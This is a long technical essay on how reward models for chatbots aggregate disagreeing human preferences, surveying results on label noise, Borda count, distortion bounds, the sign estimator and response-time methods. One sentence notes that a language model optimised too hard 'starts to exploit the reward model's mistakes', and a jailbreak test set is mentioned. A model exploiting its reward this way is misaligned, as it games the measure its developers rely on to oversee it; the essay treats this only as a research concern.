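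The success of curation doesn't show that individual judgement averaged out either. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, and their judgements then guided decisions about millions of other pairs. With t = 0.5, the variance formula gives a standard error of 0.11 for the average leaning of a group of 20. Using a model to apply the group's judgement to 26 million pairs doesn't reduce that error.

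The annotators also had less room than most to express taste. They followed guidelines written for each pair, prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded pairs where they couldn't tell which response was better. This presumably removed many mistakes, but it also removed some pairs on which people's tastes differ. The researchers acknowledge that their protocol may not fully capture minority preferences.

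The high score on Arena votes shows that the curated labels taught the model something that applies well beyond 20 people. But choosing annotators whose judgement others share is different from averaging out the differences between annotators. The score also depended heavily on the starting model. With the same curated data, an 8B Llama model predicted 77.3% of Arena votes, while an 8B Qwen model predicted 70.6%. The 79.8% score came from a Llama model also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

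The researchers describe only briefly some early experiments in which mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn superficial cues, such as text formatting. One would expect this if averaging cancels the preferences people disagree about, because any preference common to most of the labels then makes up a larger part of what the model can still learn.

### A scaling law for noisy labels

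To isolate the effect of label noise, researchers need labels whose errors they control. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) replaced human annotators with a 70B reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained much smaller reward models on its choices, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each new prompt, each small model picked the response it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates, and the researchers used the large model's score to measure how good that pick was.

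The quality of the selected responses rose very slowly with the number of comparisons M. The theory behind the experiment predicts that

$$\text{gain in true reward} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where K measures how far selection or reinforcement learning has moved the output away from what the original language model would usually produce. If K is too small, the developer leaves some of the reward model's knowledge unused. If K is too large, the language model starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

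The logarithm comes from a selection problem. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, so the most they can do is help find the best of 2M. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that best response lies about σ√(2 ln(2M)) above the average, which grows very slowly once M is large.

Under this law, repeating the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm, which fitted the smallest reward model's results almost as well, gives a figure of 150 million. Either way, returns diminish quickly even when all the labels come from a single, perfectly consistent judge, so a curve that looks nearly flat is weak evidence that people disagree.

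Aouad and colleagues then added noise by drawing each label at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. In the resulting dataset, 33.6% of the labels contradicted the large model's scores, so even a perfect copy of that model would match only 66.4% of them. The small models still learned from these labels, and the gain in true reward followed nearly the same curve. For the two sizes tested with noise, the formula explained 95–96% of the variation in results, compared with about 99% without noise.

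In the proof, noise changes the size of the guaranteed gain but not how it grows with M. The proof scores each response by the share of comparisons it wins, and this score becomes more reliable with more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues suggest that in practice a developer needs more samples before the noise averages out, but the fit of the curve doesn't show how many more.

This supports the averaging view for noise in the strict sense. All the labels come from one set of scores, with errors that are independent across comparisons. The simulated annotators have no individual tastes, and any bias in the large model counts as part of the truth. The simulation therefore tests only the s²/n term in the variance formula.

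### Varying the number of people

None of these scaling experiments changes the number of people while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. To test whether a larger pool of people dilutes individual taste, a researcher would train one reward model on, say, 12,000 comparisons by 200 people and another on 12,000 comparisons by 3,000 people from the same population, then test both on comparisons by people who supplied no training data.

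In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues indirectly tested whether having more voters per comparison improves a reward model. They sorted forum comparisons by the difference in net votes between the two answers, since a wide margin requires more voters. A model trained on pairs separated by one or two votes predicted 63.1% of Arena votes, and one trained on pairs separated by 11 or more predicted 62.5%. The extra voters made no visible difference, perhaps because a reward model already averages over similar answers to other questions. But the margin is only a rough guide to the number of voters, since an answer with 50 upvotes may narrowly beat one with 49.

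*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) kept the responses fixed and trained a reward model to give larger score gaps to pairs on which annotators agreed more. It measured agreement among the annotators of MultiPref, a pool of 227 people. The resulting model scored 3 points higher than a standard model on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, and matched the standard model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. A control version that replaced the agreement levels with random values showed no such benefit on that test.

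Several people's opinions of a pair therefore contain information that a single winning label leaves out. When Kaufmann and colleagues used each annotator's statement of whether a preference was clear or slight, the gain was only 0.6 points, which could be chance. However, RewardBench 2 mostly tests things like factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, so the larger gain may have little to do with taste. The experiment also used the same annotators throughout, so it can't show what recruiting more would do.

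Theoretical work makes the distinction clearer. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) separates the number of user-and-task combinations in a sample from the number of times each one is repeated, although it is about ranking AI models, not training reward models. Barreto and colleagues give a bound that is lowest when every comparison comes from a different person. They also describe an earlier synthetic experiment with one or two annotators. A model trained on one annotator who liked short and long responses, but not medium ones, behaved very differently from a model trained on two annotators, one who liked short responses and one who liked long ones. The experiment shows that how preferences are divided among people matters, but with so few annotators it does not show how quickly individual taste averages out.

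Existing data would allow the larger experiment. Half of Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators made at least 67 comparisons, so a researcher could draw 12,000 comparisons by taking 60 each from 200 people or four each from 3,000. With t = 0.5 and s = 2, the variance formula predicts a standard error in an average leaning of 0.040 with 200 people and 0.020 with 3,000. For a divisive question with t = 2, the standard errors are 0.14 and 0.04.

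Test accuracy might barely reflect the difference. An error of 0.04 in a score gap moves a predicted even split by only one percentage point, which would seldom change which response the model ranks first. A more sensitive test would be to train several reward models, each on the preferences of a different random group of 200 people, and measure how much their scores for the same pair of responses vary. Repeating this with groups of 3,000 would show whether the variation shrinks as the formula predicts.

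## What a pooled reward model learns from unlimited data

A reward model trained on real comparisons can be wrong because it has too few of them or because the votes themselves are misleading. Theorists separate these causes by assuming unlimited data. They also assume that a different, randomly drawn member of the population makes each comparison, and that the reward model can give any response any score. Under these assumptions, there is no sampling error and no difference between the annotator pool and the population. The model's scores then depend only on how training combines the votes of people who disagree.

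### Why the fit follows Borda count

When a prompt has two responses, training stops once the predicted vote share equals the actual one. With three or more, each score affects several pairs, and often no set of scores matches every vote share. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores then rank responses by Borda count (their average win rate). The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof.

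Let P(a, c) be the share of people who choose response a over response c, let σ be the logistic function, and suppose that all pairs come up equally often. During training, the net push on a's score from this pair is P(a, c) − σ(r_a − r_c), the actual vote share minus the predicted one. Training ends when the pushes on each score cancel:

$$\sum_{c} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c} P(a, c)$$

Dividing both sides by the number of responses, m, turns the right side into the Borda count of a and the left side into the average win rate the model predicts for a. (The sums count each response as tying with itself, which pulls all Borda counts towards one half but doesn't change their order.) The fitted model therefore reproduces every response's average win rate, even when it gets individual pairs wrong.

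Now let f(t) be the average win rate that the model would predict for a response with score t:

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c} \sigma(t - r_c)$$

Each term rises with t, so f does too. Since the Borda count of a equals f(r_a), a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The matching condition is much older than RLHF, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

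An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. Everyone values response C at 2. Sixty per cent of people value A at 10 and B at 3, thirty per cent value A at 0 and B at 3, and ten per cent value A at 0 and B at 1. People always choose the response they value more. Solving the equations above gives these predictions:

| Pair | Actual vote | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
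| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

A has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C), and most people choose it over either alternative. But B beats C so often that B's Borda count is 0.60, compared with 0.57 for A. The model therefore gives B the highest score and wrongly predicts that B would beat A in a direct vote. More votes would not change this, because the table already uses the exact vote shares.

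### What comparisons cannot reveal

Ranking responses by how many head-to-head votes they win would fix that example by putting A first. But Siththaranjan and colleagues' impossibility theorem rules out a general fix, even with unlimited data.

The proof uses two responses, A and B, and two populations. Everybody values A at 0. In the first population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so its average utility is 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. In both populations, half the people prefer A and half prefer B, so the preference data is identical. A method that receives identical data must return identical scores, and those scores will be wrong for at least one of the populations.

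This doesn't contradict the favourable theorem, under which a pooled ranking matches average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same spread for every response. Here opinions differ about B but not about A, so that condition fails. A developer can't tell from the votes whether the condition holds.

The proof assumes that people never choose against their own preference. If they instead follow the Bradley–Terry model, B wins 61% of the vote in the first population and 39% in the second, so the two populations are easy to tell apart. This noise is useful because people choose against a slight preference more often than a strong one, so the vote share contains some information about how much people care.

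*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that even with two noisy annotators and infinite data, any method's scores can be arbitrarily far from the average of the annotators' scores. Suppose B wins 60% of the votes against A. Both annotators might favour B by 0.41 points. Or one might favour B by 10 points while the other favours A by 1.39, which makes the average 4.3 points in B's favour. If the first annotator favoured B by 100 points instead, the average would rise to 49, but the vote share would barely change.

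However, that result concerns the size of the average, not its sign. With two responses and two equally represented annotators, the response with the higher average always gets more votes because the logistic curve is symmetric. A pooled model can get the order wrong only if there are more than two responses or the annotator groups differ in size.

### A mild majority and a strongly opposed minority

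Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a population with two unequal groups. Suppose 70% of people value an option at +1 and 30% value it at −10, while everyone values the alternative at 0. The option's average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10, or −2.3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, members of the majority choose it 73.1% of the time and members of the minority almost never do. Its share of the vote is

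$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.00005 = 0.512$$

A pooled reward model therefore learns a score of about +0.05 for the option, even though the average is well below zero. The minority has no way to express how much it dislikes the option. The vote share would be 51.4% if the minority valued the option at −5, and 51.2% if it valued the option at −1,000. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the loss to the population can be arbitrarily large.

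With little data, luck can produce the right answer. The next table assumes that a different person makes each comparison.

| Comparisons | Vote share's distance above 50% | Chance that the learned score is negative, as it should be |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 standard errors | 37% |
| 10,000 | 2.4 standard errors | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 23.5 standard errors | Practically zero |

Here a larger dataset makes the model more certain and more likely to be wrong. Recruiting more people doesn't help either, since every comparison already comes from a new person.

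Aouad and colleagues also derive a more general result, that the pooled fit gives less weight to the preferences of more decisive people. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the differences between the responses in a pair follow a bell curve. The pooled fit then points in the direction of a weighted average of people's preferences. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is the probability that this person chooses the first response. This product is 0.25 for someone who is undecided on a pair, 0.20 for someone with a preference of 1 point, 0.045 at 3 points and 0.00005 at 10 points.

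The paper's further claim that people with the strongest preferences are ignored in the limit overstates what its formula implies. A person's pull on the result is their weight times the strength of their preferences. As strength grows, the weight shrinks at about the same rate, so the pull levels off instead of vanishing. With a single feature that varies by one unit, someone whose preference has strength 1 has a pull of 0.21, someone with strength 10 has a pull of 0.39, and nobody can exceed 0.40. Likewise, the 30% in the example still cast nearly all their votes against the option, and training counts those votes, although it can't account for how strong the preferences behind them are.

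Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the same effect without assuming a bell curve. They show that Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile in that person's ranking of all the responses, then averages the percentiles. Two people who rank the same response first contribute equally to its score, even if one finds it life-changing and the other finds it only slightly better than the rest.

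### Evidence from trained models

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on a simple artificial problem in which responses were numbers between 0 and 1. A number below 0.8 had a utility equal to itself for everyone. Higher numbers were worth double to half the population and nothing to the other half, so their average utility was also the number itself. The trained model closely followed Borda count, which ranks a response worth 0.79 to everybody above one worth 0.9 on average, because half the population would choose almost anything over the second.

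They also trained reward models on Anthropic's data with two conflicting labelling standards. Half of the labels favoured the more helpful response and half the less harmful one, and the data didn't show which standard applied. (GPT-3.5 relabelled part of the data so that the prompts wouldn't reveal the standard.) They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the unsafe response higher in 3.7% of pairs, one trained only on helpfulness labels did so in 52.4%, and the one trained on the mixture did so in 25.1%. This shows that pooling can turn conflicting standards into a compromise that matches neither. But no one measured the responses' utility, so the test doesn't show how far that compromise was from the average.

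Aouad and colleagues measured this using simulated people. They built 200 personas from real survey participants' answers and had GPT-4o-mini estimate each persona's preference on 43,834 pairs of responses. From these estimates they derived each persona's utilities and calculated the true average. A pooled reward model trained on sampled choices ranked 11.6% of pairs the wrong way. Some of this is probably sampling error, since the paper's alternative, the sign estimator, still got 8.2% wrong. When the researchers spread the personas' preferences about three and a half times as widely, the pooled model's error rate rose to 18.2%.

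These figures suggest that pooling usually gets the order right in a moderately varied population, and that the worst theoretical cases are atypical. But real people may differ more than personas played by a single language model. Two randomly chosen personas differed by only about ten percentage points in how likely they were to prefer a given response.

### When a compromise wins

The error can also favour a response that hardly anyone likes best. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) imagine three equally large groups who want summaries of different lengths.

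| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group that wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group that slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

When people compare a medium summary with a long one, the group that wants long summaries chooses the medium one 5% of the time, and the other two groups choose it 73% of the time. The medium summary therefore wins 50.3% of the overall vote, and it wins by the same margin against a short one. The reward model gives it the highest score, although its average utility is a quarter lower than that of the short or long summary.

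The learned score gap is only 0.013, so light reinforcement learning would hardly change how often a language model writes medium summaries. But if a developer optimised the score without limit, the model would write only medium summaries. The gap would be undetectable in a small dataset, because it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons between medium summaries and the others for a 50.3% share to be two standard errors above an even split.

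### Which responses people compared

A response's Borda count depends on the responses it is compared with, so the ranking can change when a developer samples different responses, even if nobody's preferences change. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size and three responses. One group values the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4, so the averages are 4.5, 5 and 4.

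The second response beats the first in a direct vote, with 50.2%. But the first does better against the third, winning 57.5% of the time, while the second wins 52.0%. The model's ranking therefore depends on how often the third response is sampled. If it makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, the model ranks the second response highest. At 4%, it ranks the first highest. The order switches at about 3.7%, and collecting more comparisons with the same mix of responses doesn't change that threshold.

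The learned scores depend on the mix of comparisons because people disagree. If everyone shared the same preferences and followed the Bradley–Terry model, a single set of scores could fit every pair, and the mix wouldn't matter.

Procaccia and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce several versions of the same answer. In the example above, adding one paraphrase for every copy of the third response would raise its share from 2% to 3.9%, enough to change which response comes first. When they tested several language models' answers to one prompt, using language models as the annotators, near-duplicates considerably shifted a standard reward model's scores. Exact copies are easy to remove, but Halpern and colleagues note that paraphrases are harder to catch.

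Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers as competing responses and inferred how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each. Borda count ranked the answer one step above "not at all likely" first, although each group ranked it only second or third, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Moderately changing how often each answer appeared as an opponent changed the Borda winner. The result shows that real differences in opinion can be large enough to cause the problem, but the researchers picked this question from many, and it asked about people's own plans rather than their preferences between chatbot responses.

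### How much utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how far a method can fall short in the worst case, which it calls the method's distortion. Distortion is the highest average utility any response could achieve, divided by the average utility of what the method chooses, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means the method might deliver only half of the achievable average utility.

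The paper assumes that every utility lies between 0 and 1, and that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, in which the score gap between two responses is β times their difference in utility. The higher β is, the more consistently people choose the response with higher utility to them. The limits below come from the paper's formulas for unlimited comparisons. The third column assumes one comparison per person and a large number of possible responses.

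| β | How often a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion that no method can rule out | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

In a population that reaches the limit in the third column for β = 10, 4.8% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Every pair splits the vote evenly, so the data don't distinguish A from the other responses, even though its average utility is five times that of any other. Gölz and colleagues also show that Borda count can do worse than this limit. As people become more decisive, Borda count's worst case grows to at least about β, twice what the best possible method can guarantee.

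The bounds are reassuring when people choose inconsistently, because the inconsistency reveals how strong their preferences are, but they are worrying when people choose decisively. They also don't indicate how common the populations are for which a pooled model performs badly.

RLHF can do much worse when the developer limits how far the language model may drift from its starting point, as developers normally do. Distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and it is unbounded if the two responses in a pair aren't sampled independently. In the proof of the exponential result, nearly everyone values response C at 1, A at 1/β and B at 0, while a tiny minority values B at 1 and the others at 0. Almost all comparisons are against C, which usually wins, but because of the minority's votes, B beats C slightly more often than A does. If the language model almost never writes C at the start and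 the drift limit keeps C rare, training can only favour A or B, and it favours B.

With β = 10, a minority of 2 people in 10,000 is enough to cause this, and A is then worth 500 times as much as B on average. However, C must also make up more than 99.99% of the compared responses, and the language model must almost never produce it. A developer who collects comparisons on the model's own output would not have this mismatch, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case.

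### Reversing a unanimous preference

The discussion so far assumes that the reward model can give each response any score. Under that assumption, if everyone prefers X to W whenever they compare the two, and X also does at least as well against everything else, X scores higher than W. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, which restricts the possible rankings. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, illustrate this with three responses at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, can only rank them in increasing or decreasing order of position. If the feature were length and everybody liked the response of middle length best, a linear reward could not rank it first.

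A linear reward can also fail when a correct ranking is within its reach. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that training with the Bradley–Terry loss can give the higher score to a response that every annotator rejects. Nasipuri and colleagues found a wrong value in that proof, but it can be corrected without changing the conclusion. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, reduce the construction to four responses with two features. Here is a version with numbers:

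| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Y | 1.52 | −2.04 |
| Z | 1.88 | −2.75 |

Two-thirds of annotators always choose the response with more of feature 1, and the other third always choose the response with more of feature 2. The two groups disagree about every pair except W and X, where they all choose X, which has more of both features. But the best-fitting linear reward gives both features a weight between −0.9 and −1, so X scores lower than W.

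This happens because the contested pairs dominate the loss. The model matches those votes most closely with scores of roughly 0 for W and X, 0.52 for Y and 0.88 for Z, and negative weights on both features happen to produce those scores. Since W and X are almost identical, ranking them the wrong way round adds almost nothing to the loss. Collecting a million votes on each pair doesn't help, because it multiplies all parts of the loss equally.

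The reversal between W and X is tiny, but the learned weights also apply to new responses. A response with a whole unit of each feature would score nearly two points below W, although every annotator would prefer it to W.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models can fail in the same way, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded weights. The counterexamples need more responses as the polynomial's degree increases, from 4 for a linear reward to 112 for degree 10. A model that is flexible enough for a given set of responses can avoid the problem on that set. They also show that a linear reward agrees with unanimous preferences in an idealised dataset, where comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly, but it may still go against a majority.

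It is uncertain how much this matters for RLHF. Developers usually retrain the whole language model, so its features can adapt to the votes, and large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result applies better to training guided by a few written principles, with each principle treated as a voter. A response could then score higher than one that is both more helpful and less toxic. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, Nasipuri and colleagues found that a linear Bradley–Terry reward violated unanimous or majority preferences. A method designed to avoid this reduced the number of violations by only 16%.

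### The case for Borda count

Borda count has been a serious voting rule since the eighteenth century, and its result isn't necessarily bad just because it differs from average utility. Halpern and colleagues explain that it rewards broad acceptability. A response that nearly everyone finds decent can come first, while one that some people love and others hate tends to rank lower. In the summary example, choosing short or long summaries would give one group a utility of 4 and leave two-thirds of people with nothing. Medium summaries give everybody 1, which many people would consider fairer. The usual objection is that Borda count also favours bland responses.

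Ignoring the strength of preferences can also protect the majority. If 30% of people were furious whenever a chatbot explained evolution, and the other 70% mildly preferred an accurate answer, maximising average utility could let the furious minority decide. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. It's also unclear how a developer would establish that one person's −10 is ten times as large as another person's +1.

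But this protection works against minorities with good reasons to care. In the earlier example of a grant for low-income students, Borda count would rank the information lower, which would seriously harm the students who need it. Borda count also doesn't always find a compromise. If people only compare two responses, it picks the one with the majority of votes.

Borda count doesn't prevent strategic voting either. In the example with A, B and C, the 60% who like A best could falsely choose C whenever they compare it with B. B's Borda count would fall from 0.60 to 0.40, C's would rise to 0.53, and A's would stay at 0.57, so A would win. Annotators who knew how the training worked would have a reason to misreport their preferences.

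A developer who wanted another rule would have limited options without collecting other data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count is the only rule awarding points by each voter's ranking that can be calculated from pairwise vote shares alone. Other kinds of rule remain possible, such as the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win. Halpern and colleagues note that developers already switch to it, perhaps without realising, when they reduce several judgements of a pair to a majority label before training. The Copeland rule would put A first in the three-response example, in line with average utility, but in the two-group example it would still pick the option that 30% of people value at −10.

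## Which other data or methods would recover the average

A developer who wants one reward model for everybody has to decide what its ranking should reflect. Most theorists choose average utility, and Shirali and colleagues give a technical reason for it. Comparisons show how much better a person finds one response than another, but not how much either is worth to them. Adding five points to all of one person's utilities changes neither that person's choices nor the order of the averages, but it can change which response is best for the worst-off person. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities give rankings that such shifts can't change, and equal weights are the natural choice.

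Anonymous choices alone can't reveal this average in every population, so a developer has to assume something about the population or record more than the choices.

### Counting only who wins

The standard loss fits the share of votes each response receives. Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which only counts how often the annotator chose the response with the higher score, regardless of the size of the score gap. With many votes on a pair, the best prediction is therefore the majority's choice, whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

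Majority vote recovers the order of average utility if preferences vary symmetrically around the average. Suppose A and B have the same average utility. Symmetry means that for everyone who prefers A by 3 points, someone else prefers B by 3 points. The first chooses A 95% of the time and the second 5%, so their votes split evenly on average, as do the population's. If A's average utility then rises while the variation around it stays the same, everyone becomes more likely to choose A, and A wins a majority.

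The standard loss can fail even in a symmetric population. In an example from the paper, two equally large groups judge responses by two features. One group gives the features weights of 2 and −1, and the other gives them 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 and 0, so the second feature shouldn't matter. But the standard loss gives less weight to the more decisive first group. If the differences between responses follow a bell curve, it learns weights in the ratio 1 to 0.23, even with unlimited data. The majority always chooses the response with more of the first feature, so the sign estimator ranks responses correctly.

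The paper assumes symmetry for each response separately, but its proof requires symmetry in the gap between two responses. For example, three equal groups could have utilities for A that are 1 below, equal to and 1 above A's average, and utilities for B that are equal to, 1 above and 1 below B's average. Opinions of each response are then symmetric. But if the two averages are equal, the groups' gaps (A minus B) are −1, −1 and +2, and A loses the vote 47–53 instead of tying. The stronger condition holds in a class of models common in economics, where people's preferences follow a joint bell curve.

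The sign estimator can rank options wrongly when people's values are spread unevenly around the average. In the earlier example, 70% of people value an option at +1 and 30% at −10. The average is −2.3, which puts the majority 3.3 points above it and the minority 7.7 points below. The option still wins 51.2% of the vote, so the sign estimator ranks it first, just as the standard loss does. With the same 70–30 split and the majority still at +1, the estimator gets the order wrong whenever the minority's dislike is stronger than 2.33 points.

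The sign estimator also learns only the order of responses, but reinforcement learning depends on the size of reward gains, which it weighs against a penalty for drifting from the original model. Aouad and colleagues point out that if utilities are weighted sums of known features, the direction of the weights is enough, because rescaling all the scores has the same effect as changing the strength of the penalty. For more general reward models, two sets of scores with the same order can produce different chatbots.

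### Slower learning, and a test with personas

Training is harder because a small change in the scores usually changes no winners, so the training algorithm has no direction to follow. Minimising the count exactly is NP-hard in general. The researchers therefore replace the jump between right and wrong with a smooth S-shaped curve, which they make steeper as training goes on. Using the logistic loss, the usual smooth substitute, would bring back the standard method.

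The sign estimator also needs more data. Under some further conditions on the data, the error in its estimate of the weights' direction shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, rather than the usual n^(−1/2).

| Reduction in error | Extra data at the usual rate | Extra data for the sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| To a half | 4 times | 8 times |
| To a tenth | 100 times | 1,000 times |

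The slower rate makes sense because two nearly identical sets of weights rank only near-tied pairs differently, and the vote on those pairs is nearly even. The standard method converges faster, but to the wrong answer when its assumptions fail. Earlier methods for equally general populations have rates closer to n^(−1/d) for d features, so halving the error would take about 2^d times as much data.

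In the test with simulated personas, each response was represented by 2,880 numbers from a language model. With 200,000 comparisons, the standard method's weights on these numbers pointed 63° away from the true average, and the sign estimator's pointed 41° away. If responses differed equally in all directions, the two methods would rank 35% and 23% of pairs the wrong way. The actual rates were about 12% and 8%. Much of the remaining error in the weights must therefore concern differences that are rare in real responses.

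The personas' preferences weren't exactly symmetric, so the sign estimator can tolerate some asymmetry. When preferences were more widely spread, the standard method's error rate rose to 18.2%, while the sign estimator's was 11.2%. The researchers also tried using annotators' identities to sort them into groups with separate reward models. Using two groups worked better than the standard method, but using three or five worked worse than using two, and the sign estimator did better than all of them. None of these experiments tested a mild majority against an intense minority, which is where the sign estimator should do badly.

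### What the speed of a choice reveals

A minority that values an option at −1,000 casts almost the same votes as one that values it at −10, but it would probably reject the option faster. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence about two options until it is strong enough for a decision. The balance of evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, drifting at an average speed v, which equals the difference in utility. The person chooses A when the balance reaches +b and B when it reaches −b, so a larger b means a more cautious person. This gives

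$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b\tanh(bv)}{v}$$

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 2bv. The following values are for b = 1 and are in units of the average time an undecided person takes.

| Score gap | Chance of choosing A | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.20 |
| 100 | Practically 100% | 0.02 |

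Once a preference is strong, strengthening it further hardly changes the choice, but the response time keeps falling. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) use response times to learn rewards more efficiently. If everyone has the same preferences and b = 1, v equals the average choice (counting A as +1 and B as −1) divided by the average response time.

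That formula doesn't work when people disagree. In the 70–30 example, the average v is −1.15, but dividing the pooled average choice by the pooled average time gives +0.03. The option narrowly wins the vote, so the average choice is positive, and dividing it by a time keeps it positive.

The average can be recovered by converting each choice into an estimate of that person's utility difference, v, before averaging. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) derives a weight for each response time. With b = 1, a choice made after 0.1 time units has a weight of 9, one after 0.2 has 4, one after 0.5 has 1, and one after 1 has 0.16. The estimate is positive if the person chose A and negative if they chose B. Each estimate is very noisy, but the weights are designed so that its expected value is exactly that person's v. Averaging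 the estimates over many people therefore gives the average utility difference, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. In the 70–30 example, the fast rejections outweigh the slower votes in favour.

The method also has to estimate b. It uses the very fastest choices, because their frequency depends mostly on b and very little on preferences. Echenique and colleagues prove that the combined estimate approaches the true average as the data grow, provided that everyone has the same b and extreme preferences are rare enough. Their proof doesn't require symmetry. If utilities are weighted sums of known features, a developer with unlimited data could then find the response with the highest average utility, which choices alone can't guarantee.

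*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that infer a new person's preferences from examples in the prompt. It proves that choices alone are not enough in general, but choices with response times are.

In simulations with up to ten million choices, the standard method's error stopped falling at a level set by the disagreement between people, while the response-time method's error kept shrinking. The researchers also tested both methods on real data from 98 people who chose between a smaller amount of money today and $10 later. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity to the average of the individuals' preferences was about 0.998 with response times (an error of under 4°) and 0.993–0.994 without them (between 6° and 7°). The standard method was already close, at least on a simple question with two features.

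### Reading time and caution

Choosing between chatbot responses is different because reading them takes so long. At 250 words a minute, the two responses about necklaces in *Diverging Preferences* take over a minute and a half to read, however strongly the reader prefers one. Sawarni and colleagues, whose experiments include preferences between images, acknowledge that in language tasks this delay may depend on the text.

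Echenique and colleagues can correct for a delay that is the same for every choice, but they leave varying delays to future work. For long responses, they suggest adding a difficulty feature to the utility difference. This seems unlikely to solve the problem, because such a feature makes one response more attractive, whereas a long text delays the choice whichever response is picked.

People also differ in caution. If b varies, the method's estimate of b approaches the lowest value in the pool. The method then gives too little weight to careful annotators' slower choices, in effect treating caution as indifference. A careless click after 0.05 time units gets too much weight, counting as 19. If such clicks are random, they cancel on average but add a lot of noise.

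A partial remedy is to compare response times only within one person's choices. Kaufmann and colleagues rank each annotator's choices by speed, without assuming an exact relationship between speed and strength of preference. In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, this matched the standard method's accuracy with 61–83% of the data. But it requires knowing which choices came from the same person, and response times were attractive partly because they could be used without that information.

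### Two choices from the same person

Annotators' identities can help without any timing. Shirali and colleagues study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Like a pooled reward model, DPO treats the votes as if one person with the average preferences had cast them. The researchers add a correction for how much people differ:

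$$\text{vote share} \approx \sigma(\bar{g}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar{g})\,V$$

Here ḡ is the average utility gap between two responses, V is the variance of that gap across people, σ is the logistic function and σ″ is its second derivative. The correction pulls the predicted vote towards 50%, because disagreement makes the vote closer than it would be if everyone had the average gap.

The researchers prove that a broad class of methods can't recover V from anonymous choices. A developer can recover it from data that links two choices by each person, even if nobody answers the same question twice. The developer trains a second model on pairs of questions answered by the same person, to predict the chance that the person picks a given response to each. The developer then uses the same question for both halves of the pair.

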